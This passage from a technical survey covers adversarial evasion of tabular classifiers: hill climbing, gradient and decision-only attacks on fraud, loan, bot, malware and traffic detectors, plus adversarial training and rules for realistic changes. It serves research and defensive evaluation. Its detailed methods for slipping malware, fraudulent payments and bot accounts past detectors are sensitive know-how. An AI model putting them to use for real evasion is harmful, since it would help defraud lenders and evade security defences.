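There were two exceptions. On one loan network, the graph search left 53.0% of records correctly classified, slightly fewer than the 53.6% CAA left, but it took more than three times as long. On one botnet network, it reduced the share of records correctly classified from 96% to 13%, while CAPGD did not reduce it at all and MOEVA reduced it to zero.

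### When robustness depends on the test's settings

Two of the botnet networks seemed much more robust than they were because MOEVA had stopped too soon. With 100 generations, one network still classified 94% of records correctly and the other 41%. With 200 generations, both figures were below 40%, and with 1,000 they were zero. Giving CAPGD ten times as many steps made little difference on any dataset.

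Raising the distance limit from 1 to 5 sometimes made CAA less successful. On one loan network, the share of correctly classified records rose from 38.5% to 48.9%. Every adversarial example within the smaller limit is also within the larger one, so the true share cannot rise. The attack must have missed examples that it found under the smaller limit. An evaluator who tries several limits should therefore count a success under one limit as a success under every larger limit.

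The size of the limit can also decide the result by itself. *TabularBench* (Simonetto, Ghamizi and Cordy, 2024) used CAA to test more than 200 networks, including some that detect malware from 24,222 features. Under attack, the undefended malware detectors still recognised between 93% and 97% of the malware. In the 2019 malware challenge, gradient attacks got nearly all the malware past an undefended network with a similar number of features. The two tests used different data, but their limits differed far more. Unless the features are rescaled, adding one function call changes a yes/no feature by 1, which is twice the benchmark's limit of 0.5.

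### Boosted trees and tabular foundation models

Boosted trees have no usable gradient, but hill climbing and MOEVA don't need one. Kireev and colleagues ran the same greedy search on XGBoost as on TabNet. To use PGD on trees, an attacker must first train a *surrogate*, a neural network that imitates the trees' output, and examples that fool the surrogate may not fool the trees.

*Tabular foundation models*, such as TabPFN and TabICL, are trained once on large numbers of synthetic tables. The user supplies labelled rows together with the row to classify, and the model predicts the label without further training. Because these models are neural networks, an attacker with white-box access can follow their gradients, but an attacker who can only query an online service can't.

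Djilani, Simonetto and colleagues (2025), in *On the Robustness of Tabular Foundation Models*, ran CAA on TabPFNv2 and TabICL with white-box access, including access to the labelled rows. On the loan data, TabPFNv2 classified 8.5% of the attacked records correctly and TabICL 10.2%, compared with 52.6% for the most robust conventional network. Foundation models are also convenient surrogates because they need no training for the task. Adversarial examples made for them often fooled random forests and XGBoost, but fooled other neural networks less often.

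In *Attacking Tabular Foundation Models*, Nassiri, Challa and colleagues (2026) attacked TabPFN-2.5, TabICL and XGBoost on two datasets of network traffic. They trained a small neural network as a surrogate to imitate each model, ran 50 steps of PGD on it, and tested the resulting inputs on the real model. All the features were numeric, and the attack could change any of them, even to values that real traffic could not have.

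They also checked whether the attack did better than chance. Their *equal-budget random-noise control* changes every feature by a random amount within the same limit as the attack. If noise fools the model nearly as often as the attack does, the model is sensitive to any disturbance, and the attack's success is only weak evidence that the direction it found matters. They therefore report the gap between the two success rates.

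On one dataset, the gap between PGD and noise against TabICL was 35 percentage points at the smallest limit but less than 1 point at the largest. On the other dataset, the gap grew from almost nothing to 51 points as the limit rose. XGBoost showed clear gaps on both, up to 39 and 52 points, so the surrogate's gradient did transfer to the trees. At the largest limit on the second dataset, PGD fooled XGBoost on 65% of records and noise on 26%.

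The uniform-noise control is somewhat too weak because it moves a feature by half the limit on average, while PGD can move features by the full limit. Part of the gap may therefore come from PGD making larger changes rather than better ones. A control that randomly moves each feature up or down by the full limit would separate the two effects.

Hill climbing needs a similar control, such as random moves within the same budget. Eykholt and colleagues included one in their mortgage experiment, and random choices did far worse than trying every move.

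Few studies have yet compared hill climbing directly with gradient attacks on recent tabular models. Nassiri and colleagues did not run a search. *Adversarial Robustness of Kernel Machines* (Yadav, Ghosh and colleagues, 2026) uses a gradient-free attack to check image classifiers for misleading gradients, but lists only the gradient attack CaFA for tabular data.

### Training a classifier to resist attacks

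The usual defence is *adversarial training*, in which the defender generates adversarial examples throughout training and teaches the model to classify them correctly. The speed of the attack matters much more here than in a test. Kireev and colleagues trained on the fraud data for 400 passes. With 500,000 payments, that would require 200 million adversarial examples, and at one second each, their greedy search would take more than six years to generate them.

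They therefore trained with 20 steps of PGD on relaxed inputs and tested the finished models with the greedy search. They designed the relaxation to include every real change within the budget, but it also includes many impossible ones, such as half a new card. The model therefore loses some accuracy by learning to resist attacks that nobody can carry out. The separate test is essential because PGD may miss real adversarial examples.

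In the card fraud experiments, the defence worked when its assumptions were right. Attackers did well only if they spent more than the budget assumed in training. The experiments also compared the defence with a model that ignores every feature an attacker can change, which makes it immune to these attacks.

| Data | Accuracy with all features | Accuracy without changeable features |
|---|---|---|
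| Twitter bots | 77.5% | 77.3% |
| Card fraud | 75.5% | 68.5% |
| Loans | 68.0% | 55.6% |

On the Twitter data, dropping the changeable features lowers performance by only 0.2 percentage points, so adversarial training can add almost nothing. It could help most on the loan data, where the model without those features is not much better than guessing.

The loan data is also where training against a fixed budget failed to stop profit-seeking attackers. The budgets were small compared with the loan amounts. Against undefended models, the average successful attack made a profit of $400,000 to $600,000, so an attacker had reason to spend far more than the budgets allowed.

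Training with a budget equal to the loan minus a chosen profit margin worked better. Even with a margin of $1 million, it reduced the attackers' success rate by 40% without affecting accuracy. When fraudsters could change the payment amount, and with it their gain, this training still helped, but making it stricter no longer reliably made the model more robust.

Verwer and colleagues' malware results suggest that defenders don't always have to choose between a slow search and a fast relaxation. Defenders have full access to their own models, so they can use gradients to speed up a search through real inputs. In the tests, the network trained with the rounding attack missed up to 64% of the malware, while the one trained with plain GRAMS missed at most 22% and the one trained with GRAMS and random jumps at most 16%. The random jumps made training so slow that it completed only 30 of the planned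 50 passes. The resulting network also missed 16% of the malware without an attack, so its steady results are less impressive than they look.

Accuracy on malicious records alone can also make a defence seem successful when the model flags many legitimate records too. In Simonetto and colleagues' benchmark, adversarial training raised TabNet's accuracy on attacked phishing sites from 11% to 92%, but it also raised the share of legitimate sites that the network flagged from about 5% to 59%. TabTransformer, another neural network, improved less, from 9% to 57%, but its false alarms rose only from 6% to 8%, which makes it more useful.

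### Which conditions favour which method

Hill climbing is a better choice than a gradient attack when an attacker can change only a few features, most of them are categorical, and some changes are harder to make than others. It also works on any model that returns a score, including boosted trees. As the number of possible values grows, hill climbing needs more queries, and the best changes are more likely to work only in combination.

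A gradient attack such as CAPGD is better against a neural network with many numeric features if the attacker may change all of them slightly. It is also the obvious first test when time is short. For networks with thousands of yes/no features, the best approach is to use the gradient to pick candidate changes and accept only those that improve the real score. MOEVA is worth its extra queries when a gradient attack fails or when many rules connect the features.

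A defender who can run several attacks should start with the fastest and run each later attack only on the records where the earlier ones failed. If the model has categorical features, the sequence should include hill climbing, with a budget large enough to allow at least one category change. For each record, the defender should keep the successful adversarial example that uses the least of the budget, whichever attack found it.

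## Searching with only a score, only a decision or few queries

A defender can run any of these attacks on its own model. An outsider may see only the score or the decision, and may get to submit only a few records before someone notices. The score is enough for hill climbing, but seeing only the decision makes the attack much harder.

### Hiding web traffic from a censor

In the experiment by Kulynych and colleagues on Tor traffic, the person under surveillance ran the search. The classifier used the sequence of incoming and outgoing packets to predict whether the user was visiting one of 90 censored websites, and it was correct for 97.8% of test visits. Each move inserted one dummy packet between two real ones, since removing real packets would damage the page.

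The search used only the classifier's score. It disguised all 577 visits, which averaged 1,750 packets each, by adding 12 dummy packets on average and never more than 52. A search that inserted packets at random positions until the decision flipped succeeded almost as often and took 0.3 seconds per visit instead of 0.8, but it added far more packets. The classifier was therefore easy to fool, and the main benefit of using the score was that fewer dummy packets were needed.

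Existing defences against this kind of surveillance added as many as 3,000 dummy packets. Three of the four the researchers tested disguised only 70% to 80% of the visits. The fourth, BuFLO, disguised more but added the most packets.

The comparison favours hill climbing, because the search fitted its packets to one classifier, while the existing defences don't require access to the classifier. The search also worked on complete recordings, whereas a browser cannot know which packets are still to come. The 12 packets are an upper bound on the average number needed to fool this classifier. Kulynych and colleagues suggest using the figure as a baseline for judging other defences, but it does not show that users could protect themselves with so few packets in practice.

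### When every neighbour gets the same answer

When an attacker sees only the classifier's decisions, hill climbing has no scores to rank neighbours by. The small bot detector flags all four neighbours of the starting account, although their scores range from 0.1 to 2.2.

Uniform-cost search still works, but it soon needs many queries. In the Twitter detector, up to 418 records, including the account itself, lie within two moves of an account, and about 28,700 lie within four. Hill climbing with the score needs only about 110 queries to make four moves.

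### Working back from an accepted record

Lowd and Meek avoid the problem by starting from a legitimate message that the filter accepts and working back towards the spam message. Each feature records whether a word is present, and each difference from the spam message counts as one change. The search then goes as follows:

1. Start with the legitimate message.
2. Undo each change in turn. If the filter still accepts the message, leave the change undone. Otherwise, restore it.
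3. For every pair of remaining changes, try undoing both and making one new change instead. Keep the result if the filter accepts it.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until a full round brings no improvement.

Every successful step reduces the number of changes by one, so a decision is enough to measure progress.

The same idea works on the small bot detector. Suppose the owner of the starting account knows of an accepted account that posts from a mobile phone and is in the highest buckets for age and replies. Switching the app back to automation software gives a score of exactly 0, so the detector still accepts the account. Undoing either of the two remaining changes gets it flagged, and so does replacing both with the switch to mobile. The search therefore stops with two changed features, the fewest possible, but they cost $27, more than twice the $13 minimum.

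If the search undoes the replies first, it ends with a mobile account in the highest age bucket, which costs $19. Lowering the age one bucket at a time then cuts the cost to $13. So when prices differ, it makes sense to undo the most expensive changes first and to try intermediate buckets.

For a linear classifier with yes/no features and equal costs, Lowd and Meek prove that the search never ends with more than twice the minimum number of changes. Let G be the number of points the spam message has to lose. Suppose the best solution makes m changes and the search has stopped with n > 2m changes. Assume for now that the two solutions share no changes.

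The m changes in the best solution remove at least G points in total, so one of them removes at least G/m. Undoing any change in the search's solution would get the message flagged, so any n − 1 of its changes remove less than G in total. Those n − 1 changes include at least m separate pairs, so at least one pair removes less than G/m. Replacing that pair with the strong change from the best solution would keep the message accepted and save one change. Step 3 would have found this replacement, so the search cannot have stopped. If the two solutions share changes, the same argument applies to the ones they don't share.

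The search can still miss the minimum. Suppose a message's score has to drop by 1 point, and the search has found three changes that lower it by 0.34 each. Undoing one leaves a drop of only 0.68. Two other changes that lower the score by 0.5 each would be enough on their own, but replacing two of the three changes with one of these gives a drop of only 0.84. The search therefore stops at three changes, 50% above the minimum of two, which is the same as the worst result in Lowd and Meek's spam experiment.

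The proof assumes an additive score, in which a change removes the same number of points whatever else has changed. Lowd and Meek give an extreme example of what can happen without this assumption. If a classifier accepts only two records and the search starts from the one less desirable to the attacker, finding the other takes a lucky guess or an exhaustive search.

Even on linear filters, the search needed a median of 9,000 to 261,000 queries, depending on the filter and the list of words the spammer could use, and about 6.5 million in the worst case. At one test email per second, 261,000 queries would take three days. On one filter, limiting the spammer to the 1,000 most common words instead of 23,000 dictionary words reduced the median to 25,000 queries. But the median number of changed words rose from 23 to 34, because the shorter list often lacked the most useful words.

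*Query Strategies for Evading Convex-Inducing Classifiers* (2010) extends this theory to some non-linear classifiers with continuous inputs. It covers classifiers for which either the flagged or the accepted inputs form a convex set, meaning that a straight line between any two of them stays inside the set. Its algorithms get close to the minimum cost without first mapping the classifier's boundary. Mapping the boundary can take exponentially many queries as the number of features grows. The method does not carry over directly to categories, because there is no straight line of valid inputs between, for example, two card types.

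### Counting changes until the decision flips

An attacker can also build a substitute score from many decisions. If a record is close to being accepted, a few random changes will often flip the decision, while a record further away usually needs more.

In the small detector, one can take each neighbour of the starting account and count how many of its own neighbours get through.

| First move | Actual score | Next moves that flip the decision |
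|---|---|---|
| Mobile | 0.1 | 2 of 4 |
| Browser | 1.1 | 0 of 4 |
| Replies up 1 | 1.7 | 1 of 4 |
| Age up 1 | 2.2 | 1 of 4 |

The counts correctly rank the switch to mobile first, using only decisions. But they rank the browser last, although it has the second-lowest score, because a browser account needs at least two more moves. The counts are therefore rougher than the real score, and they take more queries. On a detector this small, the test moves already solve the problem, but the same idea can guide a search that is still many moves from success.

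Dang, Huang and Chang (2017), in *Evading Classifiers by Morphing in the Dark*, used this idea in EvadeHC, a hill climbing attack they tested on detectors of malicious PDF files. Their attacker can change a file only at random. Too many changes stop the malicious code from working, and a separate test shows whether it still works.

From each candidate file, the attack makes a long series of random changes and records r, the number of changes before the detector accepts the file, and m, the number before the file stops working. If r is smaller than m, the attack has succeeded, because the detector accepts a file that still works. Otherwise, the candidate's score is m − r, and a higher score is better for the attacker.

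One file stopped working after an average of 42 changes but needed 60 to get past the detector, which gives a score of −18. The attack looks for files where the gap between these two numbers is smaller. In each round, it follows 20 random series of changes, picks a file from each about three quarters of the way to the point where the file stops working, and keeps the five with the best scores. The next round starts from those five.

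Dang and colleagues assume that once a series of changes has got a file accepted, further changes will not get it flagged again. The attack can then use binary search to find where the decision flips. This takes about six queries for a series of 64 changes, whereas checking the file after each change could take up to 64. Ruling out weak candidates before measuring them exactly reduces the number of queries further.

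EvadeHC got working versions of all 500 test files past both PDFrate and Hidost. On PDFrate, it usually needed three to six rounds, or 60 to 120 series, while a purely random search needed an average of 1,048 series. The random search also queried the detector on every file in a series, so it needed up to 450 times as many queries as EvadeHC. An improved random search, which used halving and queried the detector only once per series, typically needed two to four times as many queries as EvadeHC. On Hidost, EvadeHC took about 5 minutes per file, compared with 40 minutes for the improved random search and 6.7 hours for the plain one.

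Dang and colleagues then made the detectors stricter by lowering their thresholds and allowed at most 2,500 detector queries per file. They compared EvadeHC with the improved random search and with an earlier genetic algorithm that used the detector's score. The table gives the percentage of files that evaded detection.

| Detector and threshold | EvadeHC, decisions only | Genetic algorithm, with scores | Random search, decisions only |
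|---|---|---|---|
| PDFrate, 0.45 | 100 | 100 | 91 |
| PDFrate, 0.35 | 35 | 26 | 5 |
| Hidost, −0.75 | 62 | 50 | 8 |

Surprisingly, the attack with less information about the detector did better. Dang and colleagues suggest that EvadeHC gained from measuring how close each file was to breaking, which the genetic algorithm's score did not reflect. The two attacks also search differently, and the researchers had switched off a feature that let the genetic algorithm reuse successful changes on other files. Measuring the score's value would require running the same search with and without it. Still, the results show that hiding the score is not enough to protect a detector.

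An operator may have more success by monitoring queries. EvadeHC usually submits hundreds of similar files before one gets through, so Dang and colleagues suggest that a detector could store recent submissions and look for clusters. They also suggest randomly flipping some decisions close to the threshold, which would interfere with the halving step because it relies on consistent answers. They did not test either defence.

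### Decision attacks designed for images

Boundary Attack and HopSkipJump are the best-known decision attacks on images. Boundary Attack follows the classifier's boundary in small random steps, while HopSkipJump estimates a slope from the decisions at many nearby points. Both treat inputs as continuous, so they have the same problems with categories as gradient attacks.

*Realistic Robustness Evaluation of Tabular Data Driven Models* (2026) compared these attacks with versions that produce valid categories. Without the constraint, HopSkipJump put values as high as 247,739 into a one-hot feature that should contain only zeros and ones. The constrained version produced valid records and took little extra time. It found about four times as many adversarial examples as the constrained Boundary Attack, but their median distance from the originals was greater. The two medians cover different records,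 so HopSkipJump's may be higher partly because it succeeded on harder ones.

No single attack is a sufficient test. *Beyond Gradient-Based Attacks* (2026), a study of cybersecurity classifiers, runs several score-based and decision-based attacks together because these attacks need very different numbers of queries and change inputs in different ways.

*Boundary on the Table* (Kazoom, Ratzabi and colleagues, 2025) presents a decision attack for records that mix numbers and categories. The attack makes larger and larger random changes until the decision flips, then repeatedly halves the gap between the last failure and the first success. To halve a gap between categories, it first orders them using SHAP values, which estimate how much each feature contributes to a prediction. Finally, it moves features back towards their original values, one at a time, as long as the decision stays flipped.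 This last stage resembles Lowd and Meek's search.

The researchers reported success rates of 95% to 100% on eight models and five datasets, with at most ten iterations per record. But Kazoom, the first author, withdrew the paper in November 2025, two months after its release, so these figures are not reliable evidence.

The paper gives the number of iterations but not the number of queries, which is what matters to an attacker with limited access. It also does not explain how to calculate SHAP values from decisions alone, though they normally require the model's scores. Some of the targets were very weak. One language model, not trained for the task, correctly classified only 30% of the records in a dataset of Titanic passengers, although there were just two possible answers.

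### Thousands of values for each feature

Even with score access, trying every neighbour can take too many queries. FEAT, the multi-armed bandit attack by Bao and colleagues, uses gradients to shortlist features, so it needs white-box access. Its variant FEAT-B selects the shortlist at random and needs only the score.

Both versions then choose the feature with the highest value of

average reward + √(α × variance × log t / n) + log t / n,

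where t is the total number of trials, n is the number of trials of that feature, and α controls how much the search explores. The reward measures how far changing the feature moves the classifier towards the wrong answer. The last two terms favour features with few trials. Suppose one feature has an average reward of 0.3 after ten trials and another has 0.2 after one, with no variance in either. At t = 11, the first gets 0.3 + 0.24 = 0.54 and the second 0.2 + 2.40 = 2.60, so the search tries the second again before dismissing it.

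Bao and colleagues compared both versions with forward stepwise greedy search, which tries each new change together with every subset of the earlier ones. The table gives the average number of queries and the success rate. The attacks could change up to 14 features in the malware data and five or six in the other datasets.

| Data | Stepwise greedy, score only | FEAT-B, score only | FEAT, gradient and score |
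|---|---|---|---|
| Yelp reviews | 24,000; 97% | 2,057; 90% | 887; 97% |
| Network attack reports | 37,000; 80% | 2,500; 74% | 111; 92% |
| Windows malware | 213,256; 88% | 9,959; 87% | 5,923; 91% |
| Health records | 58,000; 84% | 7,108; 94% | 20; 94% |

With only the score, FEAT-B used 8 to 21 times fewer queries than the greedy search. Its success rate was up to seven percentage points lower on three of the datasets and ten points higher on the health records. The limit of 1,000 seconds per record may explain the greedy search's lower success there, since its average run took almost half that time.

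Gradients helped most when a few features mattered far more than the rest. In the network reports, changing one log entry shifted the classifier's confidence by more than 0.5 on average, while no other entry shifted it by more than 0.2. A random shortlist can easily miss that entry. For the malware features, which all had similar effects, the gradient reduced the number of queries by only about 40%.

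FEAT's lowest query counts are hard to interpret. According to the researchers' formula, the attack tries every value of each shortlisted feature. Each entry in the network reports has 1,103 possible replacements, so a single feature should take more queries than the reported average of 111. The count may leave out some of these trials. The comparison between FEAT-B and the greedy search does not have this problem and is more relevant to an attacker who sees only the score.

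### Attacking without any queries

*Addressing Key Challenges of Adversarial Attacks and Defenses in the Tabular Domain* (2024) divides attacks without access to the model's internals into those that query the model repeatedly and those that rely on *transfer*, in which adversarial examples made for a surrogate also fool the real model.

Kulynych and colleagues tested this with the minimum-cost examples they had found for their logistic regression on Twitter accounts. They trained four other models on the same data and measured how many of the examples fooled each one.

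| Model | Accuracy | Examples that only flip the decision | Examples with 75% confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Larger neural network | 80% | 49% | 84% |
| Smaller neural network | 83% | 38% | 95% |
| Boosted trees | 87% | 74% | 95% |
| Support vector machine | 88% | 73% | 100% |

Kulynych and colleagues suspect that a minimum-cost example often exploits a weakness that only the target model has. The search looks for the easiest way to fool that model and stops as soon as the model misclassifies the example. Reaching 75% confidence takes more changes, which make the account look more like the human accounts in the training data. All the models were trained on those accounts, so the others are more likely to classify it as human too.

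Part of the effect comes from the larger margin. Suppose a second bot detector uses the same points table as the small one but adds 0.4 to every score. The $13 change scores −0.3 on the first detector and 0.1 on the second, which flags it. The $19 change, which gives 75% confidence on the first detector, scores −1.2 and −0.8, so it gets past both. An attacker who cannot query the real detector may therefore find the extra $6 worthwhile.

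Transfer was easier in this test than it would usually be, because the other models had the same features, buckets and training data as the logistic regression, all of which an outsider would have to guess. The examples also came from only 41 accounts, so small differences between the models mean little. The gap between the two kinds of example is more convincing, because it was at least 21 percentage points for every model.

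This also matters for the Tor users, because a censor is unlikely to let them query its classifier. They would have to run the search on their own copy and rely on the disguised visits also fooling the censor's classifier. Kulynych and colleagues did not test this but expected results similar to those for the Twitter accounts. Their search stopped as soon as the decision flipped, so many of the disguised visits might fail against a different classifier. Users could continue the search to a higher confidence, but this would require more than 12 dummy packets per visit.

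## Which changes are realistic

A successful search finds a record that gets past the classifier, but the attacker still needs a real account, payment or loan application that produces this record. Many studies skip this step. *Beyond Gradient-Based Attacks*, for example, points out that the number of packets in a connection limits the number of bytes, but none of its five attacks enforces such rules.

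### Five requirements

A realistic change has to meet five requirements.

| Requirement | Meaning | A change that breaks it |
|---|---|---|
| Valid values | Every field holds a value that can occur | A card becomes 60% Visa and 40% Mastercard |
| Control | The attacker can influence every field that changes | A borrower edits a credit bureau's records |
| Direction | Each field moves in a direction the attacker can move it | An account becomes a year younger |
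| Rules between fields | The fields are consistent with each other | A loan doubles, but its rate, term and monthly instalment stay the same |
| A real object or action | The attacker can produce something that has this record and still serves its purpose | A phishing page loses the form that collects passwords |

An evaluator needs only the changed record to check its values and the rules between its fields. Ben-Tov and colleagues give an example of a web page whose record fails both checks. A yes/no field for whether the page uses a certain email function has the value 0.5. The record also lists 100% of the page's links as empty and 20% as leading to other sites. Either percentage could occur on a real page, but not both together.

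Whether an attacker can change a field, and in which direction, also depends on the original record. A three-year-old account can't be turned into a one-year-old account, even though one-year-old accounts exist. Control also depends on who the attacker is. Someone who builds a phishing page decides almost everything about its address and structure, while a borrower can choose the size of the loan but can't change past repayments. Zeng and colleagues list credit-bureau records, a platform's internal risk scores and account history among the fields that an attacker cannot freely change.

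Anything the attacker makes has valid values and consistent fields, so a record that comes from a real object or action also meets the other four requirements. Those four are still useful because testing a record is much easier than building the object behind it, but a record can pass all four tests without matching anything the attacker can make.

### Does the true class have to stay the same?

Researchers who work on images usually also require that the changed input still belong to its original class. If someone repaints a picture of a cat until it shows a dog, a classifier that labels it "dog" is right. Kireev and colleagues reject this requirement for tabular data. They argue that a change is a threat if the attacker can make it, can afford it and achieves their goal with it, whatever the new record's true class. Kulynych and colleagues note that a Twitter bot remains a bot however its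 owner changes the account, so those changes always meet the requirement.

The case for the requirement is stronger in lending. The true class there is whether the borrower will repay, which depends partly on the fields that the classifier reads. A borrower who moves to a better-paid job may be a better risk, so the lender may be right to approve the loan. Counting this as a successful attack makes the classifier look weaker than it is. Training the classifier to resist such changes would reduce the weight it gives to income, making it less accurate and causing it to reject applicants who have become able to repay.

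However, nobody can observe whether a borrower would have repaid a loan that exists only in a test. To enforce the requirement, an evaluator would need a second model to predict repayment, and that model might make the same mistakes as the one under test. If the second model wrongly rated a fraudster's application as a good risk, the test would leave out an attack that could cost the lender money.

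Different actions can produce the same record. An applicant's stated income may rise from $40,000 to $60,000 because of a promotion or because of a lie, but only the promotion improves the applicant's ability to repay. An evaluator therefore has to decide which action each move represents. The argument of Kireev and colleagues holds for stolen cards and false statements, which leave the true class unchanged. A promotion is not an attack, though it is still useful to know how strongly the classifier responds to one.

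### Do valid moves guarantee realistic records?

Kulynych and colleagues build their transformation graph so that any chain of moves leads to an account that could exist. The attacker searches the graph and then repeats the moves on the real account. This argument has four premises:

1. The search starts from a real account.
2. Every move turns an account that could exist into another one that could exist.
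3. The owner can make the same moves on the real account, and the classifier then reads the record that the search predicted.
4. The account is still a bot afterwards.

The search starts from real accounts, and a bot stays a bot throughout. If every move also preserves validity, every record the search reaches is valid. But each move changes one feature and leaves the others unchanged, which may not be possible for a real Twitter account.

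In the main experiment, the graph allows even an account's age to decrease, which no owner can make happen, but none of the ten adversarial examples listed in the paper uses such a change. Two of them make the account one bucket older, which could mean waiting up to three months.

Four of the ten examples reduce the number of tweets. An owner can delete tweets, so a decrease is realistic, even though the services in the experiment with real prices did not offer it. But deleting a tweet also removes its links, and the detector has a separate feature for the total number of links. In two of the four examples, the number of links also falls by a bucket. In the other two, it stays in the bucket that starts at 57, while the number of tweets falls to 55 or fewer. Such an account can exist if some tweets contain several links, but an owner who puts one link in each tweet could not produce it just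 by deleting tweets.

The researchers knew about this kind of problem and removed three features from the data, such as the ratio of followers to friends, because without the original tweets they could not calculate how the moves would change those features. However, they kept the average numbers of likes and retweets per tweet, which have the same problem. For example, an account with 20 tweets and 40 likes averages 2 likes per tweet. Deleting 10 tweets that nobody liked raises the average to 4, but in the graph it stays at 2.

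Changes to the apps are harder to judge. Five of the ten examples go from one app to two, and another two go from three apps to two. The detector also uses the total number of apps as a feature, and this feature did not change bucket in any of the ten. For all seven examples to be consistent with that, totals of one, two and three would have to be in the same bucket.

Some buckets hold more than one count, such as the lowest bucket for replies, which contains both 0 and 1. But with twenty buckets cut at quantiles, any count that more than 5% of accounts have becomes the upper edge of a bucket. If more than 5% of accounts used exactly two apps, totals of two and three would be in different buckets. The paper does not give the edges for this feature, so it is unclear whether totals of two and three share a bucket. The examples could also be consistent because the six "apps" are really types,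 such as "mobile" and "automation", and an account may use two programs of the same type.

The graph method remains valid despite these cases, but its guarantee covers only the moves the builder wrote down. The builder has to check each move against the classifier's other inputs.

### Fields that have to change together

Leaving every impossible record out of the graph prevents contradictions, but if each move changes only one field, it can also cut off records that are possible. Suppose the total number of apps has to match the list of apps. An owner who starts using a second app changes both fields, but changing either one alone gives a contradiction, so the search can't reach the new record.

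Loans have the same problem, because the amount, rate and term determine the monthly instalment:

instalment = amount × r(1 + r)ᵗ / ((1 + r)ᵗ − 1),

where r is the monthly interest rate and t the term in months. At 1% a month, a loan of $10,000 costs $332 a month over 36 months and $222 over 60 months. A loan of $8,000 costs $266 a month over 36 months.

Suppose a loan classifier adds up the points below and a constant of −0.9 and flags an application if the total is above 0.

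| Feature | Points for each value |
|---|---|
| Amount | $10,000: 0.3; $8,000: 0.2 |
| Term | 36 months: 0.2; 60 months: 0.5 |
| Instalment | over $300: 1.0; $250 to $300: 0.6; under $250: 0 |

An application for $10,000 over 36 months has a score of 0.3 + 0.2 + 1.0 − 0.9 = 0.6. If the search may only visit consistent records and change one field at a time, it fails at once, because changing the amount, term or instalment alone makes the three inconsistent. It therefore misses the same loan over 60 months, which is an ordinary application with a score of −0.1.

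One solution is a *compound move*, which changes several fields at once. Here, one move would set the term to 60 months and the instalment to under $250. The other solution is to take the instalment off the list of moves and recompute it after every change. The attacker then chooses only the amount and the term, and the search finds the 60-month loan on its first move. Recomputing works well when a formula fixes the field exactly, but compound moves are better when several combinations are possible. For example, a fraudster who switches phones may change the device, operating system and browser together, and the evaluator can list the combinations that real phones have.

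When a field is recomputed, an additive score may no longer be additive in the attacker's choices. In the loan example, extending the term lowers the score by 0.7 and reducing the amount lowers it by 0.5. Doing both lowers it by only 0.8, because both changes reduce the instalment, and the drop to the instalment's lowest points counts only once. The proof that hill climbing uses the fewest possible changes on additive scores therefore does not cover such moves.

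The search could also pass through impossible records, as long as the final one is valid. This works on a copy of the model because the attacker submits only the final application to the lender. On a live system, every query has to be an application that the lender will accept for scoring.

### Restricting the moves, repairing or filtering

An evaluator can apply the rules at different points in an attack. *Restricting the moves* means generating only valid neighbours, with compound moves where necessary. *Repairing* means allowing a step to break a rule, then correcting the record before the next step. *Filtering* means running the whole attack without the rules and discarding invalid results at the end.

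Filtering takes the least work, but it can be badly misleading. In the loan example, a search without rules lowers the instalment to under $250, gets a score of −0.4, and stops because the decision has flipped. The filter then discards the record, and the evaluator may conclude that no valid change would have worked.

FraudBench (Zeng et al., August 2026) measured how much this matters by attacking neural networks with CAPGD, the gradient attack for tabular data. It counted *valid flips*, records that changed the model's decision and obeyed all the benchmark's rules. After each step, the repair overwrote the instalment in the loan data with the value from the formula. In the payment data, it restored each category's encoding to a row with a single 1. A further version also locked the fields that an attacker cannot influence. The table gives averages over three runs.

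| Data | Filter at the end | Repair after each step | Repair with locked fields |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loans | 3.7 | 2,071.0 | 2,832.3 |
| Online payments (IEEE-CIS) | 0 | 93.7 | 4.3 |
| Simulated card payments | 0 | 17.0 | 13.0 |

On the loan data, filtering alone would have found about four successful attacks, although more than 2,800 were possible. A gradient attack shifts many numbers slightly at once, so the instalment hardly ever still equals the result of the formula. Almost every attack therefore failed the filter for a reason unrelated to the model's robustness.

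Locking fields had opposite effects on the loans and the online payments. On the loan data, the repaired attack flipped about 2,830 decisions whether or not fields were locked, a total calculated from the benchmark's number and share of valid flips. Without locking, 27% of these flips broke a rule. The repair corrects only the instalment, so the attack could still produce, for example, a borrower with more open credit accounts than accounts in total. Locking such fields keeps them at their original, consistent values, and the attack did not need to change them to succeed. This probably explains why the number of valid flips rose.

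Locking the fields that a fraudster cannot change cut the total on the online payments from about 198 flips to 4, because the model there relied mostly on those fields. Under attack, it then ranked fraudulent payments above legitimate ones almost as well as it did without an attack, scoring 0.412 compared with 0.433. Zeng and colleagues conclude that an evaluation should treat validity and control separately. The risk to the defender depends on how far the fields that predict fraud overlap with those that the attacker can change.

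These counts do not carry over to hill climbing. FraudBench's distance limit rules out every change of category, so all the valid flips on the payment data came from changes to numbers. A search that can switch the card type might find others. Hill climbing also never produces a fractional value for card type, so a filter would remove fewer of its results for that reason. Its results would still fail the filter on the instalment if it changed one field at a time.

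The counts also include some flips that no borrower would want, because a flip is any change in the model's decision, including one that makes a reliable borrower look like a bad risk. The borrower is allowed to change the loan amount, so some flips may come from asking for less money, which can make approval the right decision.

Filtering can change which model looks best. Zeng and colleagues tested three models on the online payments with Square Attack, a random search that needs no gradient. The neural network ranked first when they counted every attacked record and last when they counted only the valid ones. Its score after filtering was 0.432, almost the same as its score without an attack. The filter had removed nearly all the damage, so the new order probably reflects how well the models perform on ordinary payments.

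*Realistic Robustness Evaluation of Tabular Data Driven Models* presents AURORA, a testing tool that repairs each record once, after the attack has finished. The repair rounds numbers where necessary and keeps only the largest entry for each categorical feature. AURORA also gives less weight to results that are invalid or very far from the original records. On a network intrusion detector, HopSkipJump changed 81.8% of the decisions without the repair, and the weighting reduced this to 0.12%. With the repair, the attack changed 42.9%, and the weighting did not change that figure.

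The tool summarizes its tests as a robustness score from 0 to 100. With unrepaired attacks, the detector scored 83 on average and 73 against the strongest attack. With attacks that produced valid categories, the scores fell to 65 and 13, respectively. Attacks that produce impossible records can therefore make a model look safe, because a careful evaluation discounts most of their successes.

However, the fall from 73 to 13 exaggerates the effect of validity, because it comes mostly from one attack, A2PM, which only the second set of tests included. Without A2PM, the tool's formula gives a score of about 55 against the strongest remaining attack. The formula also has a loophole, since one of its three parts, the loss of accuracy, counts invalid records in full.

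AURORA's validity test covers only the form of the categories. A UDP connection could pass with the state "reset", even though UDP has no resets. The researchers leave dependencies between features to future work and suggest enforcing validity at every step of the attack instead of at the end.

It makes sense to combine the three approaches in hill climbing. The list of moves can leave out locked fields and impossible directions, which also saves queries. A formula can recompute fields such as the instalment before the search scores each neighbour. A final filter then checks for mistakes in the list of moves. If it rejects many results, the evaluator should correct the moves and run the search again.

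### Learning the rules from data

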